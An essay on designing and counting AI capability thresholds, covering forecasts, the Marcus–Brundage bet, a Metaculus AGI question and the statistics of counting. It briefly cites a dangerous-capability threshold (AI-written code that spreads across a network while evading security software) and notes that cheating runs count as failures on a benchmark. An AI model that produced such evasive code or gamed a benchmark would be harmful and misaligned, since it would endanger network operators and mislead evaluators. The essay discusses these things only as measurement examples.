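A threshold fixed in advance can still be badly chosen. Many thresholds are based on human performance. One forecast in *Hurtling through 2026* requires an AI to play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. Human baselines are easy to understand, but their difficulty depends heavily on which person is chosen and the conditions they work under. A lawyer with a day and a law library is much harder to match than the same lawyer with an hour and no books.

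A threshold can also be based on whether the result would be useful. In *how close is ai to taking my job*, a researcher at Epoch AI counts an AI as successful only if the researcher would use its output in practice, on the first try. One task was to replicate an interactive web interface for a complex economic model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, built an interface that worked but had so many factual errors and missing parts that it was unusable. The researcher gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2027. A benchmark with partial credit might have given the failed attempt a decent score, but a more patient colleague might also have accepted it, so this kind of threshold depends on whose job is being tested.

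A threshold can also mark the point where a capability becomes dangerous, as most thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks do. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* gives the example of an official who worries that software developers at power stations and similar sites could use AI to attack their own employers. These insiders can already program and know the systems, so help with either changes little. The harder step is getting from one computer to the rest of the network without being noticed. One possible threshold is therefore the ability to write code that does this with a high probability of evading standard security software. The guide recommends thresholds that are convenient to measure, closely tied to the threat, and easy for experts to agree on once the results are in. To meet the last criterion, "high probability" would need to be defined as a number.

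### Thresholds as early warnings

The thresholds above mark capabilities that matter in themselves. A capability can also be worth watching because other capabilities depend on it. Cremer and Whittlestone (2020), in *Canaries in Technology Mines*, call such capabilities canaries, after the birds that warned miners of gas. Their method for finding canaries has three steps.

1. Ask experts from many fields what AI can't yet do, and turn each limitation into a milestone. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend asking people about what they know, such as the limits of the methods they use every day, rather than asking them to guess the path to human-level AI.
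2. Have the experts draw a map with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first makes progress on the second more likely. The arrows can have weights to show how strong each link is.
3. Look for the milestones with the most outgoing arrows. These are the canaries, since progress on them could unlock progress in many other places.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried this for AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant work. They interviewed 25 experts, 14 from machine learning or computer science and the rest from fields such as psychology, philosophy and neuroscience. Among other things, they asked what deep learning would never be able to do. The answers produced more than 30 milestones, from grammar to causal reasoning.

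The two candidates with the most outgoing arrows were the ability to form abstract, symbol-like representations and flexible memory. Abstract representations might support grammar, mathematical reasoning and forming concepts. Flexible memory is the ability to store knowledge, recognise when it applies and reuse it. The argument for flexible memory was that an AI can't keep learning from changing data unless it can retrieve and revise what it learned before.

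This was only a demonstration. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map themselves, without involving the experts or assigning weights, and they call it one of many possible maps. Counting arrows also has a weakness similar to that of a latent index, where splitting one benchmark into two gives it more influence. The part of the map that shows flexible memory has five arrows leaving it, and two of them lead to "dynamic data" and "continual learning", which sound like nearly the same thing. Merging them would remove one of flexible memory's arrows, although nothing about AI would have changed. Many of these splits came from the interviewees' wording.

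A canary is also not yet a threshold, because it has no benchmark or score. Both would be fairly easy to choose for flexible memory. *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 0% for long-term memory storage, which suggests that flexible memory was still worth tracking five years after the interviews. "Symbol-like representations" would be much harder to test for, since a model might get the right answers without them. Cremer and Whittlestone also warn that a good account of what AI lacks could help people build the missing capabilities.

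### Proxy tasks and Newman's criteria

Newman, whose essay is about choosing the task, wants milestones that are clearly defined and easy to evaluate, indicate real economic and social impact, measure what people care about rather than a proxy, and have no degenerate solutions.

A proxy is an easier question that stands in for the real one. People used chess to test whether computers could reason, and the bar exam to test whether AI could practise law. GPT-4 passed the bar exam although it lacked the reliable long reasoning and dependable memory that a lawyer needs. Newman attributes this to the fact that proxies tend to be small, closed worlds. That makes them easy to mark, but it also lets a machine succeed with methods that don't work anywhere else.

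A degenerate solution meets the wording of a milestone but not its purpose. For example, a simple program called Racter would have met the milestone "AI publishes a book" in 1984 with *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*. Publishers would probably have had no interest in the book if a person had written it.

Using real work could solve both problems, but real work changes as AI improves. Newman considered measuring the share of open requests on public software projects that an AI could resolve. But once AI can handle a type of request, people will use it to clear those requests, leaving open only the ones it can't do. The score could therefore stay near zero however good AI became. Newman calls such milestones "self-polluting". One could keep today's requests as a permanent test, but then the solutions may leak into training data, and the people who would have judged the fixes have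 moved on.

Newman chose about ten milestones but thought only two met all the criteria: acing the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. Even the Putnam seems to be a proxy for mathematical research. Any benchmark with fixed tasks probably has this weakness to some degree, so it makes sense for a threshold list to state the real question next to each proxy. For example, a reader could then accept that AI has passed the bar exam and still doubt that it can practise law.

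### What a complete entry contains

Here is a badly written threshold: "AI can do a full day of office work by 2027."

It is unclear whether "can" means once or usually, whether a full day is one long task or fifty short ones, and whether "by 2027" includes 2027. The table below resolves these ambiguities, using the made-up office benchmark from earlier.

| What to fix | Repaired entry |
|---|---|
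| Benchmark, version and split | Office Tasks 1.0, the 200 private tasks. If the maintainers correct the test, use the corrected scores for the same tasks |
| Tools and scaffolding | Web browser and office software, one general-purpose agent program for all tasks, no human help |
| Attempts and budget | One attempt per task, at most $100 of computing |
| Statistic | Task length, in hours of human work, at a 50% success rate. Cheating runs count as failures |
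| Comparison | The central estimate is at least 8 hours, before rounding |
| Deadline | The evaluator publishes the result by 31 December 2027 |
| Contamination rule | No credit if the developer had access to the private tasks or their solutions |
| One system or any system | Any system counts, but one system must do all the tasks |
| Judge | The benchmark's maintainers, or a named substitute if they stop testing |

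Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps. It can greatly affect the model's performance, so the Pokémon forecast allows only a generic scaffold and no special fine-tuning.

The number of attempts can matter even more. A system that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) of solving it at least once in ten independent tries. Either number could appear in an announcement as the system's score.

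If the office horizon is estimated at 9 hours, with an interval from 5 to 16, the system meets the repaired threshold but would miss a stricter one that required the whole interval to be above 8 hours. Either rule is fine, as long as the group picks one before it sees the estimate.

Benchmarks can also fall out of use. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after an audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems it examined. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July because about 30% of that test's tasks were also broken. Anyone who set a 2027 threshold on either test now needs a rule for handling it, and will have to write that rule already knowing the scores.

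Some public forecasts already contain several of these elements. Mantic's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* reproduces Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu's bet on slower AI progress, in which one threshold is a score above 90% on a mathematics benchmark with no calculator. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gives a 90% probability that by the end of March 2027, AI agents will do software tasks that take humans 8 or more hours, at a 50% success rate. Khoja names METR as an evaluator but also allows "other publicly available evaluations". GPT-5.6 Sol would meet this threshold even on METR's lowest figure of 11.3 hours, but the forecast doesn't specify whether a figure counts when the evaluator distrusts it.

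### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Some capabilities are hard to reduce to a score. The best-known attempt to fix thresholds for them is a bet from 30 December 2024 between Gary Marcus, a scientist and author who is sceptical of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. They agreed on ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

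| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including the plot twists and jokes; read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text; write short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines |
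| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level scientific discoveries; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check |

The books, screenplays and discoveries must come with "little or no human involvement".

If Brundage loses, $20,000 goes to a charity Marcus chooses, and if Marcus loses, $2,000 goes to one Brundage chooses. At these odds, Brundage needs to be about 91% confident of winning (20,000 / 22,000) for the bet to be worth taking. But soon after the bet began, 54 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave him a 17% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*).

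Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks, so it can miss only two. Three of the tasks require prize-level work, and AI must do at least one of them for him to win. If it falls short on both books and screenplays, it has to do everything else on the list, including the Nobel-level discovery.

The bet relies on a panel of judges that both sides must agree on. The judges have broad discretion, can consult anyone they like, and may take months to reach a verdict. They decide whether each task was feasible by the deadline with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, so a task can count even if nobody has made an AI do it. Most thresholds, by contrast, require someone to have run the test. The ten tasks can't be split among ten completely separate systems. Some tailoring is allowed, and the judges decide how much.

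Marcus and Brundage clarified some of the terms after drafting them. Biographies and obituaries now have to match the length and quality of obituaries in *The New York Times*. The mathematics task, which originally covered "arbitrary" proofs, changed more. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about how it was set up and discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had first framed it. Marcus and Brundage then limited the task to proofs that build on existing libraries of computer-checked mathematics, or that could do so with a limited number of extra pages, with the limit to be announced. The AI must now convert all 20 of 20 papers from different fields. Even a system that succeeds on 97% of papers would get all 20 right only about 54% of the time.

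Changes like these are harmless if they are dated and made before the results come in. Neither of these is dated, so a reader in 2028 will have to trust that both were made before the results.

### Where the bet stands

*25 AI Predictions for 2025* (Marcus, 2025) forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. Marcus counted this as correct in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* and doubted that AI had solved any. *2025 in AI predictions*, an independent review, agreed that AI had not solved four but said it could perhaps pass the reading task. On 2 September 2026, Marcus put the number solved at "approximately zero" in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*.

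That is one party's count, and it now looks too low. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came with a version in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. Producing that version is not the same as the 20-paper test, but a system that can help formalise a proof of that size is probably close to passing it, and the judges only need to find the task feasible.

The same proof is weaker evidence for the discovery task. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) argues that the proof took months of extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. Alpöge says that Claude far outpaced him near the end, but that he had steered the work towards the right setting. On either account, it is hard to say that humans had little or no involvement. A judge would also have to decide whether a theorem is a scientific discovery.

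Writing may be the bigger obstacle for Brundage. In late November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at it. If they still can't write prize-level books or screenplays at the end of 2027, Brundage needs them to succeed at all eight of the other tasks. Marcus therefore seems more likely to win, although AI could improve a lot in a year at the current pace.

### Judged tasks and numeric thresholds

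The bet avoids some of the problems that Newman describes. A judge can reject a book like Racter's, and writing an Oscar-level screenplay is clearly different from passing a multiple-choice exam. The drawback is that two careful people can follow the same tasks for nearly two years and not know how many AI has completed. Even the task that specifies a number, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, must be done "reliably", which could mean nine programs out of ten or 99 out of 100.

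Anyone can check whether a published score is above a numeric threshold such as 80%, but someone still has to argue that 80% on that test matters. A number also doesn't help much if nobody has defined what it counts. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* marked this false "in the relevant sense", on the grounds that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. Amodei had not said whether he meant lines of code, or whose code he meant, so someone who counted lines at a single company might have marked it true.

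Judged thresholds work best when the loser is willing to concede. In 2025, Besiroglu bet Litt that within five years AI would produce number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal, at a computing cost of at most $100,000 each. "Good enough for the *Annals*" is as vague as anything in the Marcus–Brundage bet, but Litt had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. It helps that Litt is a mathematician who can judge such a paper himself. Thousands of readers of a public scorecard can't be relied on to agree like that, so the scorecard should probably use numerical thresholds where possible and judges only for capabilities that have no decent benchmark.

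### The case against a fixed list

A fixed list reflects what its makers thought was important, and that judgment may become outdated. The milestones in Cremer and Whittlestone's 2020 interviews include grammar and recognising that hidden objects still exist, but not programming, which later became one of the main uses of AI. Marcus and Brundage left out robotics, partly because they didn't want the bet to depend on unpredictable hardware, so their count won't change if household robots arrive in 2027.

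Cases can also arise that nobody foresaw when the rules were fixed. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis since 2000. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from a "pre-AI era" and the institute had not decided whether to pay.

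The usual fix is to update the list, but this brings back the problem that pre-registration was meant to solve. Suppose the group with the four made-up tests has met three of its thresholds by June 2026 and then adds two new ones for robotics. If it counts all six together, the result drops from 3 of 4 to 3 of 6, and AI suddenly seems to have got worse. If it also drops the speech test because everyone now passes it, the result becomes 2 of 5.

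The group can avoid this by leaving the old list unchanged and reporting the additions separately, as 3 of 4 from the December 2024 list and 0 of 2 from the June 2026 list. The two counts still aren't directly comparable, because whoever wrote the newer thresholds knew much more about what AI could do. If a rule turns out to be broken, the group can likewise publish the result under the original wording alongside the result under a dated correction.

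## The arithmetic of counting

The formula for a threshold count is short. Let B_i(t) be the best score that any AI system has reached on benchmark i by date t, and let τ_i be the threshold on that benchmark. The count is then

N(t) = the number of benchmarks i for which B_i(t) ≥ τ_i

On a benchmark where lower scores are better, such as the speech test, the sign becomes ≤. For the four made-up tests, N is 1 in June 2025 and 3 in June 2026. Because B_i(t) is the best score so far, N(t) can't fall unless someone corrects or withdraws an old result.

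This count covers the whole frontier, so a different system can meet each threshold. The 3 of 4 in June 2026 might come from a mathematics model, a game-playing program and a transcription tool, each meeting only one threshold. A single system's count includes only the thresholds that system meets, so it would be 1 for each of these three. No single system's count can be higher than the frontier count.

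The frontier count tracks what at least one AI system can do, which is often enough for someone worried about one dangerous capability. Someone who wants to know whether AI has become general needs the count for a single system. That count is harder to get because the same system has to take every test. Ho and colleagues, for example, had scores for only about a fifth of their possible model-benchmark pairs. If a missing score counts as a miss, the single-system count is only a lower bound.

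### Why rescaling doesn't change the count

The main advantage of counting is that N(t) doesn't change when we rescale scores in a way that preserves their order, provided we rescale the thresholds too, because no score crosses its threshold. Each benchmark can have its own rescaling, so we can switch from hours to doublings on the office tasks and leave the mathematics exam in per cent.

An average doesn't have this property. Here are two made-up systems, with a threshold of 0.4 on both tests.

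| System | Test 1 | Test 2 | Average score | Average of the square roots | Thresholds met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1 of 2 |
| Y | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.69 | 2 of 2 |

X is ahead overall on the raw scores, but Y is ahead on their square roots. Taking square roots doesn't change the order of the scores on each test or the number of thresholds X and Y each pass.

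Rounding is an exception because it can turn two different scores into the same number, so it doesn't fully preserve their order. If the threshold is 80%, a score of 79.6% misses it before rounding to the nearest percent and meets it after.

Conversely, if a summary of one system's results is unchanged by every order-preserving rescaling, it can depend only on the pattern of hits and misses, apart from exact ties. Some such rescaling turns a score of 51 into a 99 and leaves the threshold of 50 where it is, so the summary can't depend on the size of the margin. It can still be a plain count, a weighted count, or a rule such as "at least eight of ten".

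With several models, we also know their order on each benchmark. One could treat every benchmark as a set of matches between pairs of models and calculate Elo ratings from the wins and losses. Rescaling a benchmark's scores doesn't change these ratings either, but the method needs many benchmarks, and a model's rating depends on which other models are included.

### The same method in poverty measurement

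Economists count thresholds to measure poverty, partly for the same reason. Alkire and Foster (2011), in *Counting and multidimensional poverty measurement*, use two kinds of cutoff. The first is set for each dimension, such as income, schooling or health, and determines whether a person is deprived in it. The second is the minimum number of deprivations for a person to count as poor.

Much of the data used to measure poverty is ordinal. If someone's rating of their own health goes from "poor" to "fair", their health has improved, but nobody can say how many years of schooling that improvement is worth. In *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, an earlier version of the paper, Alkire and Foster (2009) point out that the number of deprivations stays the same under any monotonic transformation of the data and the cutoffs. This is the same result, with people in place of AI systems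 and deprivations in place of missed thresholds.

The method also prevents a surplus in one dimension from making up for a shortage in another. With an average, a large income could cancel out a lack of schooling, but in a count of deprivations, income above the cutoff makes no difference. A count would also distinguish the two imaginary systems from earlier that both averaged 90%. If the threshold on each ability were 80%, the system with zero on memory would meet 9 thresholds and the other would meet 10.

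But ignoring how far something is above the cutoff makes more sense for poverty than for AI. A poverty measure is meant to describe people below the line, so it doesn't need to change when a rich person gets richer. People who track AI usually care a lot about how far the best systems have gone past a threshold.

### Vaintrob's case for milestones

Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher who has written about how people misread AI benchmarks, also recommends tracking milestones. She compares a benchmark score to a reflection in a funhouse mirror, because the choice of tasks exaggerates some parts of an ability and understates others. Suppose a model's score on a set of 300 mathematics problems rises by 20 percentage points, or 60 problems. The same increase could occur because the model became much better at mathematics or because it gained one skill that 60 similar problems all needed.

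She therefore thinks such scores are good for roughly ranking models and for checking whether a model can do a particular thing yet, but not for deciding whether progress is speeding up. She worries less about natural units such as METR's time horizon. Combining many benchmarks doesn't reassure her much, since benchmark makers may share the same biases.

This supports threshold lists, but Vaintrob recommends tracking the milestones directly, without combining them into an overall number. She would show how much models have improved by putting samples of their work side by side. Her objection applies to threshold counts because they are also overall numbers made from milestones. A count of "6 of 10" looks like 60% of the way to something, which is usually wrong.

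Printing the list next to the total lets readers see which thresholds are missing. The total is then only a short label for the list, though people will still quote it alone.

Vaintrob describes one case where counting might work. Suppose researchers split an important capability into many fairly independent sub-skills, and AI acquires these at roughly random times. The share acquired so far then indicates how close the whole capability is, even if nobody knows which sub-skill will come last.

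Suppose there are 20 sub-skills, and AI is equally likely to acquire each one at any time during a period of unknown length. If AI has 5 of them after two years, the whole period is probably around 2 × 20/5 = 8 years. This estimate is rough, because with slightly different luck AI might have had 3 or 7 by then, which would give about 13 or 6 years. The estimate also fails badly if the last few sub-skills are all hard for the same reason.

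Existing threshold lists don't come close to meeting these conditions. Most of their entries are benchmarks that were well known at the time or tasks that seemed impressive, and nobody claims that the entries add up to one capability.

### How counts and averages are related

Counts and averages are closely related. Suppose a system has normalised scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 on four benchmarks. Its performance profile gives the share of benchmarks on which it scores at least τ, for every threshold τ from 0 to 1.

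| Common threshold τ | Benchmarks at or above τ | Height of the profile | Width of the step | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| above 0.1, up to 0.4 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.225 |
| above 0.4, up to 0.6 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.100 |
| above 0.6, up to 0.9 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 |
| above 0.9 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The areas add up to 0.5, which is also the mean of the four scores, (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 4.

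The area under the profile equals the mean score whenever scores lie between 0 and 1. A system that scores 0.6 on a benchmark reaches every threshold from 0 to 0.6, so that benchmark adds a strip of length 0.6. With n benchmarks, each strip has a height of 1/n, and the total area is the sum of the scores divided by n. The mean is therefore the share of benchmarks on which the system reaches the threshold, averaged over all possible common thresholds, while a count uses just one threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the profile has a height of 0.5 because the system reaches that threshold on 2 of the 4 benchmarks.

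A second system with scores of 0.55, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.45 has the same mean and also gets 2 of 4 at a threshold of 0.5. It beats the first system 4 to 3 at a threshold of 0.4 but loses 2 to 0 at 0.6. The profiles cross, which neither the mean nor a single count would show. If one system's profile is never below another's, that system does at least as well at every common threshold and on the mean.

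Most threshold lists have a different threshold for each benchmark, such as 80% on one and 8 hours on another. To draw the benchmarks on one profile, we can rescale each one so that its threshold lands on 0.5. Rescaling doesn't change the count, so the profile's height at 0.5 is the same however we rescale. The rest of the curve and the mean depend on the rescaling we choose.

Elizabeth Dolan and Jorge Moré (2002) introduced performance profiles in *Benchmarking optimization software with performance profiles* to compare programs that solve optimisation problems. Some of these problems take a fraction of a second and others take hours, so an average of the running times mostly reflects the few slowest problems. Dolan and Moré divide each program's time on a problem by the best time any program achieved on it. The profile shows the share of problems that a program solves within, say, twice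 the best time. A program that fails on a problem doesn't meet any threshold there, so the comparison doesn't require an invented running time for it.

Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend similar profiles for programs that learn to play Atari games. Researchers often trained a program only a few times per game and reported a single average, even though results varied a lot between runs. Agarwal and colleagues put a confidence band around the whole curve so that readers can see whether the gap between two programs could be luck. A group with enough data could publish such a profile next to its threshold count.

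### What a count throws away

If the threshold is 80%, scores of 20% and 79% both count as misses, and the difference between them is lost. When values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), recording only whether each one is above or below the median keeps 2/π, or about 64%, of the information about the average. A hundred hits and misses therefore estimate the average about as precisely as 64 exact values.

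A threshold preserves the most information when it is set at the median. A threshold one standard deviation from the median preserves about 44% of the information, and one two standard deviations away preserves about 13%. The thresholds on an ambitious list are initially far above what current systems can do, so nearly every early result is a miss and the count provides very little information.

These percentages assume that the distances between exact values are meaningful. If only the order of the values is reliable, the percentages overstate how much information a count loses. A count therefore loses more information for time horizons, which have a natural unit, than for scores on a mixed set of exam questions.

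We can keep information about near misses by measuring how far each score falls short of its threshold. When the data allow it, Alkire and Foster replace each deprivation with the gap as a share of the cutoff. On the made-up office tasks, with a threshold of 8 hours, the gap shrinks from 75% to 38% as the best system goes from 2 hours to 5. If we measure in doublings from 1 hour instead, it shrinks from 67% to 23%, so the result again depends on the choice of units.

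A plain count gives every threshold the same weight. A. B. Atkinson and colleagues, whom Alkire and Foster quote, defend equal weights when the components are "not grossly different" in importance. Lists of AI thresholds often don't meet this condition. In the Marcus–Brundage bet, for example, following the plot of a new film counts as much as making a Nobel-level discovery.

The thresholds can be weighted, because rescaling doesn't change a weighted count either. Alkire and Foster describe the option of dividing the weight between groups first and then within each group. Suppose a list has six mathematics thresholds, all of which AI has met, and two robotics thresholds, neither of which it has met. The plain count is 6 of 8, or 75%. If mathematics and robotics each get half the weight, the result is 50%. But someone has to choose the weights, and counting was appealing partly because it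 avoided that kind of choice.

Correlated thresholds cause a less visible problem. Systems tend to reach them at about the same time, so each one adds less independent evidence. Vaintrob guesses that 20 benchmarks showing the same trend might be worth about three independent ones. The usual formula for the effective number of independent measurements is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of measurements and r is the average correlation between them. For 20 benchmarks with an average correlation of only 0.3, the result is 3.0.

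Zhu found that a single factor dominates the scores, which suggests that correlations between real benchmarks are fairly high. If a count rises from 2 to 7 of 10 in a few months, a single improvement may have carried AI past all five additional thresholds. That would still be a real improvement, but it's weak evidence that AI has become broader.

Once a list is completed, as AGI.CLOCK's has been, its count can't show further progress. Harder thresholds delay this, but they also keep the count near zero for longer at the start.

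### Noise at the threshold

Small measurement errors hardly matter on a graph of scores, but they can decide whether a system passes a threshold. Suppose a system takes a 100-question test with a threshold of 50%, and its true accuracy is 48%, meaning that it would answer 48% of all possible questions of this kind correctly. Its score will typically be about 5 points above or below 48, so it has a 38% chance of getting 50 or more right and passing, even though its true accuracy is below the threshold.

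A frontier count uses the best score of any system, which makes false passes more likely. If five equally good systems each take an independent test with a 38% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.62^5, or 91%. With ten such thresholds, each two points above the systems' true scores, the expected count is about 9. Because the count keeps the best score so far, a lucky pass also stays in later counts.

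A system can also fail by bad luck. One with a true accuracy of 52% has a 31% chance of failing a single test. But a system that fails can be retested, whereas nobody rechecks a pass.

Larger tests produce far fewer false passes. With 1,000 questions, the system at 48% passes about 11% of the time, and the best of five passes 44% of the time. With 10,000 questions, a false pass is very unlikely. But the hardest benchmarks tend to be small. FrontierMath Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so each one is worth 2.4 percentage points.

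Another remedy is to require the lower 95% confidence bound on a system's accuracy to be above the threshold. On the test with 100 questions, a system would need at least 59 correct answers to pass a 50% threshold. Under this rule, the system at 48% passes only about 2% of the time, and the best of five about 9%. However, a system with a true accuracy of 55% would pass only a quarter of the time, so using a strict rule with a small test means recording achievements late.

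Repeat runs are often the easiest remedy, but they reduce only the luck that varies from run to run. Suppose the threshold is 50 correct answers on a fixed set of 100 questions, and the system always gets 40 right, always gets 44 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 16. Its average score is 48, and it passes a single run 23% of the time. If the rule uses the average of ten runs, it passes about 0.1% of the time. But if these 100 questions happen to be easier for this system than most questions of the kind, every run will have the same bias, which only new questions can correct.

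Neither remedy helps when the result depends on how the test was set up. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, using special software to connect it to the test. With the benchmark's standard software it scored 62.7%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Whether it met a threshold of 80% would depend on the software, even if the test were repeated many times.

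### "All of n" and "k of n"

Many people want a yes or no answer, such as whether AI is now general or who has won the bet. That requires a second cutoff, for how many thresholds must be met. The rule can range from "at least one", the loosest, to "all of n", the strictest. Rules in between have the form "at least k of n", like the eight of ten in the Marcus–Brundage bet.

The choice of k matters a lot. Suppose ten thresholds each have the same chance of being met by a certain date, independently of the others.

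| Chance for each threshold | All ten | At least eight | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 38% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 35% | 93% | almost 100% |

If the ten thresholds were perfectly correlated, every entry in the first row would be 70% and every entry in the second would be 90%. A forecaster who treats correlated thresholds as independent will therefore underestimate the probability of "all of n" and overestimate the probability of "at least one".

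An "all of n" rule is satisfied only when systems meet the last threshold, so one badly chosen threshold can delay the answer for years. Alkire and Foster make a similar criticism of the rule that anyone with at least one deprivation is poor. With many dimensions, that rule classes most of the population as poor, and a single deprivation may have a cause other than poverty. Measures used in practice have set higher minimums, such as 3 deprivations out of 26 in a 1985 study of poverty in Britain and 2 for extreme poverty in a 2003 UNICEF report on children.

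The best-known "all of n" rule for AI is probably a question on Metaculus about the first "weakly general" AI system. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, sets four criteria:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges chat by text and try to tell the program from a person
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense about what pronouns refer to, such as WinoGrande
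- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT (a score of 600 in 2016), using only images of the exam pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

One "unified" system must do all four tasks. It should be able to explain its answers on the SAT and describe what it is doing in the game, so that a bundle of four specialised programs doesn't qualify. The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system or its developers credibly state that it meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

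In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote that AI had met three of the four criteria, all but the Atari game. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT. That is a frontier count of 3 of 4, but it uses a different model for each criterion, and the question is about a single system.

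Some of the three are also doubtful under the question's own wording. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reports scores of at most 77.7% on WinoGrande and just under 90% on the original Winograd questions. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande. GPT-3 therefore didn't meet the Winograd criterion, though AI very probably has by now, since newer models do much better. GPT-4's 700 on SAT mathematics is well above the 600 threshold, but it was trained on much of the internet and had almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams. The 2026 text of the question no longer limits how many SAT exams a model can have seen.

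The question was still open in October 2026. Metaculus's median forecast was 23 June 2028 in June, and by October it had moved up to 3 September 2027. It seems odd that forecasters expected to wait that long for a 1984 video game when AI was already solving research problems in mathematics. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so it can learn unfamiliar environments quickly. *Montezuma's Revenge* also requires precise timing, which might still be hard for a language model. But it's quite possible that a current system could meet all four criteria and nobody has run the test.

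With a "three of four" rule, the question would probably have resolved in 2025, since GPT-4.5 could plausibly have met the first three criteria by itself under the newer wording. Both rules use the same four thresholds and test results, but their answers are already more than a year apart.

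## What past threshold lists recorded

In April 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong claimed there was a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this was far too high. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven events and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of them would happen in time. (AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, or roughly AI that can do any mental task a person can.)

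| Event | Threshold in native units | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | more than 80% correct | in every subject, not just on average |
| One very large training run | 10^30 operations, or $1 billion of hardware at cloud prices | for a single model, self-driving excluded |
| MATH, competition mathematics problems | more than 90% correct | no calculator or computer code |
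| APPS, competition-level programming problems | more than 80% solved | one attempt each, and the program must pass every test |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | gold medal | questions clearly not in the training data |
| Dish-washing robot | errors below 1%, in less than 120% of the human time | ordinary dishwasher, no pre-programmed movements |
| Tesla's self-driving software | fewer than 1 major mistake per 100,000 miles | includes mistakes that a human driver prevented |

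Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 that at least two of the events would happen by 1 January 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against $500 that at least two would happen by 1 January 2030.

The "two of seven" rule is easy to meet. If the events were independent and equally likely, each would need only about a 23% chance of happening by 2026 for the first bet to be fair, and about 34% by 2030 for the second. Correlation between the events would have helped Barnett and Besiroglu, cutting their chance of losing the first bet to as little as 23%.

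Barnett said when he made the 2030 bet that he expected to lose it. He was risking $500 to win $1,500, so he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. Several readers reasonably objected that the bet therefore didn't contradict the LessWrong post. Helm-Burger needed to be 75% confident to break even, so someone who believed the post's 30% could reasonably have turned the offer down. People who expect a catastrophe also have less reason to accept such a bet, because they would have little use for money that arrives after it.

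### How the bet ended

Within three months, Barnett began to doubt that he would win. In June 2022 Google's Minerva model scored just over 50% on MATH, where the previous record was 6.9%. Barnett lowered his estimated chance of winning to about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. By November he expected to lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, and Besiroglu followed on 23 December. Helm-Burger accepted the money but kept the option of returning it if the world turned out unexpectedly well.

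When Barnett conceded, he didn't think he had technically lost yet. GPT-4 had just averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but he doubted that it was above 80% in all 57 subjects. By his reading, 0 or 1 of the 7 thresholds had been met, but he still paid out on the first bet almost three years early.

The count would have barely moved in the eleven months between Barnett offering the bet and giving it up. He changed his mind because of the size of the jump on MATH, which would not have affected the count until the score passed 90%.

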